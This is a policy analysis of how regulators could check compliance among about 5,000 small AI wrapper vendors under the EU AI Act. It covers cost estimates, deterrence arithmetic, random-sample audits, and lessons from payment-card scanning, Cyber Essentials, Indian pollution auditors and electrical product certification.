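Much of the political argument about the Act's cost has been about the third row. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller included the cost of a quality management system in a critical study, and Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. The staff's argument is reasonable for a maker of medical scanners but much weaker for a wrapper company founded last year. The Digital Omnibus now lets most small firms meet some of these requirements more simply, so the cost to such a company is probably well below €193,000, though nobody seems to have measured it.

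Industry estimates are higher still. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites a German AI Association study that estimates the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. That figure can't be typical for the CV vendor, which is allowed to assess its own product.

When a vendor does need an assessor, fees may also be only a small part of the cost. Notified bodies' fees make up less than 10% of what device makers spend on compliance, according to industry figures cited by Team-NB. The association rejects the Commission's claim that reforms to conformity assessment would save €2.1 billion a year, because its members' revenue is only €475 million. But if that is less than 10% of the total, manufacturers spend more than €4.75 billion, and a saving of €2.1 billion is possible if the reforms also reduce manufacturers' own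 work.

The total cost of the Act also depends on how many systems are high-risk. The earlier estimates ranged from the Commission's 5% to the 25.4% that the appliedAI Institute found among German startups. Among 5,000 vendors, those rates would mean 250 to 1,270 companies. The institute's 12% figure for generative AI startups would mean 600.

### When cheating stops paying

A vendor that skips its high-risk duties saves money every year until someone catches it. Let c be that yearly saving, p the chance of an inspection during the year, q the chance that an inspection finds the breach, and F the fine. The vendor's expected fine is p × q × F, so cheating doesn't pay when

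p × q × F ≥ c.

Suppose that c is €30,000, close to the full estimate by Renda and colleagues, and that inspectors find 70% of the breaches they look for. If the fine is €300,000, then

p ≥ 30,000 ÷ (0.7 × 300,000) = 14%.

The authorities would need to inspect about 714 of 5,000 vendors a year if the fine were €300,000, the maximum for a vendor with a turnover of €10 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, the ceiling of 3% of turnover limits the fine to €60,000. With that fine, the authorities would need to inspect 71% of vendors, or about 3,571 a year.

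Some vendors are too small for fines alone to deter them. Even if inspectors visited every vendor every year, the fine would have to be at least €30,000 ÷ 0.7, or about €42,900, to deter them. A vendor with a turnover below €1.43 million can't legally be fined that much. Actual fines may also be lower than the maximum.

The calculation leaves out losses that may be larger. An authority can take the product off the market, and customers who hear about the breach may leave. If these losses come to €500,000, being caught costs the small vendor €560,000 in total, and p falls to 7.7%.

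| Cost of being caught | Inspections needed among 5,000 vendors | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| €300,000 fine | 714 | 32 |
| €60,000 fine | 3,571 | 161 |
| €60,000 fine and €500,000 in lost business | 383 | 17 |

The last column assumes 72 hours per inspection, as in Paul and Nandy's manual audit, and 1,600 working hours a year. An inspection of an unwilling vendor could easily take longer.

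Deterring cheating also takes fewer inspections when a vendor pays a cost only once. If the €30,000 were a single payment for work that lasts five years, cheating would save €6,000 a year, and a €60,000 fine would need an inspection rate of only 14%. A vendor that has to do the work after being caught saves even less, because cheating only delayed the expense.

Publicity therefore matters a great deal for small vendors, because a published decision can drive away their customers, while a €60,000 fine that nobody hears about does little. National authorities that keep their decisions private may lose much of the deterrent effect.

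No inspection rate will deter a vendor that doesn't know it is breaking the law. A company that mistakenly thinks a recruiter's final decision makes its CV tool low-risk has no reason to weigh a fine against the savings from not complying. Someone needs to point out the mistake, which takes much less time than 72 hours of inspection.

### Measuring the failure rate with 100 inspections

Finding every non-compliant vendor is expensive, but estimating how many there are is cheap. Suppose an authority draws 100 vendors at random, inspects them, and finds that 20 fail. The usual approximate 95% interval for the true failure rate is

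0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.20 ± 0.078,

or about 12% to 28%. The number of vendors in the whole market doesn't appear in the formula. A correction for it multiplies the margin by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of vendors and n the size of the sample. With 5,000 vendors the margin shrinks from 7.8 percentage points to 7.8, since the difference disappears in rounding. With 500 vendors it shrinks to 7.0. To halve the original margin, the authority would need about 400 inspections.

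At 72 hours each, 100 inspections would occupy four or five people for a year. Lawmakers could learn from the results whether self-assessment works tolerably well or fails for a quarter of vendors. The results would also provide a baseline for later inspections, since inspecting only vendors that attracted complaints can't show how common breaches are.

The estimate has three practical weaknesses:

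- **There is no list to draw from.** The EU database covers only registered systems, so the sample would miss vendors that wrongly think they don't have to register. An authority could add products from software marketplaces and public purchasing records.
- **Inspectors miss breaches.** If they find only 70% of failing vendors and never accuse a compliant one, 20 observed failures suggest about 29 real ones.
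- **Vendors may refuse.** If 30 of the 100 don't cooperate and 20 of the other 70 fail, between 20 and 50 of the original sample may be failing. Authorities can compel answers where the law gives them that power, but academic researchers can't.

A sample also doesn't identify the other vendors that are breaking the rules. If the true rate is 20%, about 1,000 of the 5,000 vendors are breaking them, but the authority has found only 20, so the other 980 can keep advertising that they comply.

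### Six ways to check many firms

| Design | Coverage | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered self-assessment | Every firm, with outside audits for the largest | Low for small firms, high for large ones | Small firms mostly check themselves |
| Verified self-assessment | Every firm that applies | A few hundred euros for a small firm | The assessor reads answers without testing the product |
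| Automated scans | Every product with a public page or account | Very low per product | Products behind a customer's login stay hidden |
| Shared assessment of components | Every product that uses the component | High once, then low per product | The finished product may still fail |
| Checks by model providers | Every customer of the provider | Low for authorities | The provider earns money from the firms it checks |
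| Random audits | A sample, though every firm may be chosen | High per audit | Most firms escape inspection in any given year |

### Payment cards and scanners that missed the faults

The payment-card industry has used tiered checks for about two decades. Contracts with banks and card networks require companies that handle card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. The largest merchants generally need a yearly assessment by a qualified assessor. Smaller ones usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many online shops must also have an approved company scan their systems every three months. This lets the industry cover a large number of merchants while reserving its experts for those that handle the most cards.

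In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the scanning part. They built BuggyCart, an online shop with 35 known security faults that they could switch on and off, and submitted it to six scanning services. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops with major faults still received certificates. The researchers then ran their own simple scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have counted as a failure.

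Violations differ in seriousness, so the 86% figure isn't the share of shops that criminals could easily rob. The scanners' result is more worrying, because the researchers knew exactly which faults they had put into the shop. Scanning services also face the same commercial pressure as other paid certifiers.

An AI authority could copy the experiment. It could build a clinic assistant that misreads children's doses, hides its AI notice on small screens and fails to log one type of request, then pay several testing firms to assess it. Any firm that certified the assistant would have to explain why. At a relatively small cost, the test could measure the reliability of thousands of certificates.

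Tiers also need a sensible measure of risk. Card networks mainly count transactions, which works fairly well because a breach at a large shop exposes more cards. An AI vendor with few customers can do serious harm if its product calculates doses, so size alone would be a poor measure. The AI Act's risk categories are better, but vendors choose their own category.

### Cyber Essentials and cheap verification

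Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, adds a light outside check to self-assessment. It covers five basic defences against cyberattacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and malware protection. A company answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an assessor from a licensed certification body marks the answers. A firm with fewer than ten employees pays a little over £300 before tax, and the certificate lasts a year. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test of the company's systems.

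The scheme issues tens of thousands of certificates a year, so a light check can reach thousands of vendors. Certified firms are still a small share of British businesses. Demand comes partly from the government, which requires the certificate for some contracts.

The British government has reported that organisations with the scheme's protections in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate, because firms that volunteer for a security check were probably more careful already. But the protections themselves are useful, since many attacks exploit old software or weak passwords.

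The basic scheme works at this price because its questions are specific. An assessor can see from a written answer whether a company claims to install important updates within 14 days. "Do you use AI responsibly?" would be useless in the same questionnaire. An AI version might instead have the clinic vendor confirm that:

- users see an AI notice before their first question;
- logs record the version of the model that produced each answer;
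- staff repeat a fixed test within 14 days of any change to the model;
- a named person can switch the product off;
- every claim on the website has a date and a document behind it.

A dishonest vendor could lie on all five points. The assessor might still catch the lie by asking for the latest test file, and the signature would make it harder for the vendor to deny its answers later. Honest but disorganised vendors may be more common, and filling in the form would reveal the work they had not done.

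### Scans of public behaviour

Software can look at far more products than people can. Ogundoyin and colleagues took three days to collect public information on 9,245 chatbots from OpenAI's store. Reviewing them all by hand to find the medical ones was slower. They put questions to only a sample of the medical chatbots, partly because of OpenAI's usage limits.

A regulator's scanner could look for AI notices, marks on generated images, broken links to privacy policies and certificates that don't appear in the certifier's register. It could repeat this every quarter and save a dated copy of each page, which would show when a claim appeared and whether it disappeared after a complaint.

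Scans work badly for products that only paying customers can use, which includes most software for clinics. A vendor might also recognise the scanner and show it a better version of the product. And a scan can report false breaches, for example when a notice appears on a screen the scanner never reached, so a person should check each result before anyone accuses a vendor.

Automatic monitoring inside the vendor's own systems could fill part of the gap. Paul and Nandy propose a graduated response to changes in a product. Minor signals trigger an automatic retest within four hours, more significant ones also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a newly discovered capability leads to a full reassessment. An authority could use similar levels to decide when a vendor must send it a new report, instead of requiring one after every prompt edit.

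### One assessment for many products

Thousands of wrapper products may run on a few dozen models. If 5,000 vendors each spent 20 hours studying their model's documentation and known weaknesses, the work would take 100,000 hours, and most vendors would repeat what others had done. Assessing ten widely used models four times a year, at 200 hours per assessment, would take 8,000 hours a year. Vendors could then spend their time on their own prompts and documents.

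Vendors that use the same AI model could share some checks. For example, one person could check the upstream model provider's public summary of training content once for all of them. Renda and colleagues recognised this possibility when they wrote that a developer's costs would vary depending on whether an AI system it bought and built into its product was already certified.

Vendors would still have to test their finished products. A shared report might show that a model handles medication names well, but not whether the clinic assistant retrieves the right page of a clinic's protocol. An error in the report would spread to every vendor that relied on it. The report should include the test questions and results, so that a vendor can repeat the tests that matter for its product. It should also list the exact model version and expire when the model company changes the model.

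### Model companies as gatekeepers

An upstream model provider is in a good position to notice some kinds of misuse. It knows which accounts use its models, can usually examine at least some of their traffic, and can cut off a customer within minutes. A market surveillance authority may need weeks just to find out who runs a product. Large model companies already have usage policies they could enforce this way.

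OpenAI's store shows how incomplete this control can be. OpenAI uses both automated and human reviews there, yet Ogundoyin and colleagues found many apparent policy violations. Some, such as dead links to privacy policies, would have been easy to spot.

The same data suggest that OpenAI could enforce the policies with less work by reviewing the accounts that publish the most chatbots. One account had published 690 of the 6,233 medical chatbots, and the top 20 had published 1,620, or 26%. Outsiders could not do this as easily, because the store gives little information about who the developers are or what they know about medicine.

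Products sold directly to clinics are harder for a model company to check. Some business customers have agreements that the model company won't keep their questions and answers, which protects patients but limits later investigation. Even if the model company could read every question and answer, it wouldn't know whether a dose in an answer was right for the patient or whether a doctor corrected it.

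Model companies also have mixed incentives. They lose revenue when they drop a customer, and they may sell products that compete with that customer's. A company could adopt a strict rule to protect patients or to remove a rival, and the affected vendor might struggle to tell which. Authorities could reasonably ask model companies to report obvious deception and pass on information about dangerous products, but letting these companies decide whether small vendors comply with the AI Act would give them too much power over those vendors.

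### Random audits, and who pays the auditor

Of these designs, only random audits both estimate the failure rate and give every vendor a reason to behave. Their success depends on the auditor's honesty. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested auditors' honesty in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher.

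For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. It is still unusually good evidence that the same kind of inspection can be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on who hires the inspector.

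AI vendors could pay a flat fee into a similar fund, which the authority would use to hire testing firms. A second firm could repeat a tenth of the audits without knowing the first firm's results. Judging medical answers is harder than measuring pollution, so both firms would need to use the same test questions and grading rules before a disagreement could be treated as a sign of dishonesty.

### Do certified products turn out safer?

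A common argument for third-party checks comes from household electrical goods. In the 2010s the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, a trade association for testing and inspection companies, organised surveys comparing products whose makers had declared conformity themselves with products that a third party had certified. It reported dangerous faults in about one in six self-declared products and fewer than one in a hundred certified ones.

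The federation's members sell certification, so they had an interest in this result. A maker that pays for certification may also be more careful, or sell more expensive products, than one that doesn't. The surveys can't separate these differences from the effect of the tests. The gap is too large to ignore, but a fairer comparison would use similar products at similar prices, bought at random by someone with no stake in the result.

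In 2010 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, refused a European Commission request to accept manufacturers' own declarations for electrical equipment used at work. OSHA was not convinced that self-declaration would protect workers as well as third-party testing, and it lacked the powers and money to police products after sale. It was making a decision about the American system and did not measure which products were safer. Its decision is still consistent with the deterrence calculation, because self-declaration saves manufacturers money before sale but leaves authorities with more to do afterwards.

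The electrical comparison probably makes certification look more effective for AI than it would be. A kettle that passes a test in March will be much the same in June, but by then a wrapper product may have a different model, prompt and document collection. AI products would need frequent retesting for certification to have a similar effect. No published study seems to compare self-declared and independently certified AI products in this way.

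### A combined scheme for 5,000 vendors

The designs have different weaknesses, so an authority could combine them. The scheme below assumes 5,000 vendors with one product each, of which 600 (12%) are high-risk and fully subject to the AI Act's rules. It also assumes ten widely used models with four important updates a year, 1,600 working hours per person and a cost of €80 an hour. These numbers are illustrative.

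| Check | Work each year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard signed statement from every vendor | 5,000 statements, half an hour each to check for gaps | 2,500 |
| Quarterly automated scans | 3,200 hours of upkeep, and one hour for each of 1,000 suspicious results | 4,200 |
| Shared model assessments | 40 assessments of 200 hours | 8,000 |
| Verified questionnaire for high-risk vendors | 600 questionnaires, six hours each | 3,600 |
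| Random audits of high-risk vendors | 120 audits of 72 hours | 8,640 |
| Random checks of other vendors | 100 checks of ten hours | 1,000 |
| Investigation of complaints | 100 cases of 72 hours | 7,200 |
| **Total** | | **35,140** |

This would take about 22 full-time people and cost €2.8 million a year, or €562 per vendor. Manually auditing every vendor would take 360,000 hours, or 225 people, and cost €5,760 per vendor. If 25% of the vendors were high-risk instead of 12%, and the scheme still audited a fifth of the high-risk ones, it would need about 30 people.

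The estimate is probably optimistic, because it leaves out court cases, translation, computing and the work of notified bodies. When the Commission planned the AI Office's larger role under the Digital Omnibus, it expected to need 50 more enforcement staff for at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 others on large platforms. That is about one person for every six or seven systems, not counting hundreds of smaller ones. At that rate, checking the 600 high-risk vendors alone would take about 90 people. Many wrapper products are simpler than the systems the AI Office supervises, so the right number may be between 22 and 90.

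The random audits would inspect 20% of high-risk vendors each year. With q at 0.7, a cheating vendor would have a 14% chance of being caught. Cheating would then be unprofitable only if getting caught cost the vendor at least €30,000 ÷ 0.14, or about €214,000. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 million, a fine could account for at most €60,000. The rest would have to come from publication or withdrawal, so the scheme should publish audit results once vendors have had a chance to correct mistakes.

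Authorities can't legally require all of this today. They can inspect vendors for compliance with the Act, but a statement about the OECD principles or WHO guidance would have to be voluntary, or a condition of selling to public buyers. If hospitals refused to buy from vendors without a current statement, vendors would have a strong reason to take part even if their risk of a fine was small.

Several kinds of claim would remain largely unchecked:

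- **Broad alignment with principles.** The scheme could check a vendor's tests of its own tenets, but not whether those tenets do the OECD principles justice.
- **Accuracy on a customer's documents.** An auditor might test the clinic assistant with sample protocols, but a mistake could depend on how one clinic formats its dosage table.
- **Human oversight in daily use.** A working override button doesn't show whether a tired recruiter uses it.
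- **The contents of upstream training data.** A vendor and its auditor would still depend on what the model company discloses.
- **The current version of most products.** About 80% of high-risk vendors would get through a given year without a random audit, and an audited product could change the following week.
- **Vendors outside the scheme.** A company that sells through private contacts and never registers might stay unknown until a customer complains.

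Buyers can reduce some of these gaps more cheaply than authorities can. When a clinic tests the assistant on 30 of its own dosage questions after an update, it checks the version its staff will use, on documents no central auditor has seen. If clinics sent the scheme the answers the assistant got wrong, the scheme's staff could tell whether 40 clinics had each made a small mistake in their protocols or the vendor had made one mistake that affected all of them.
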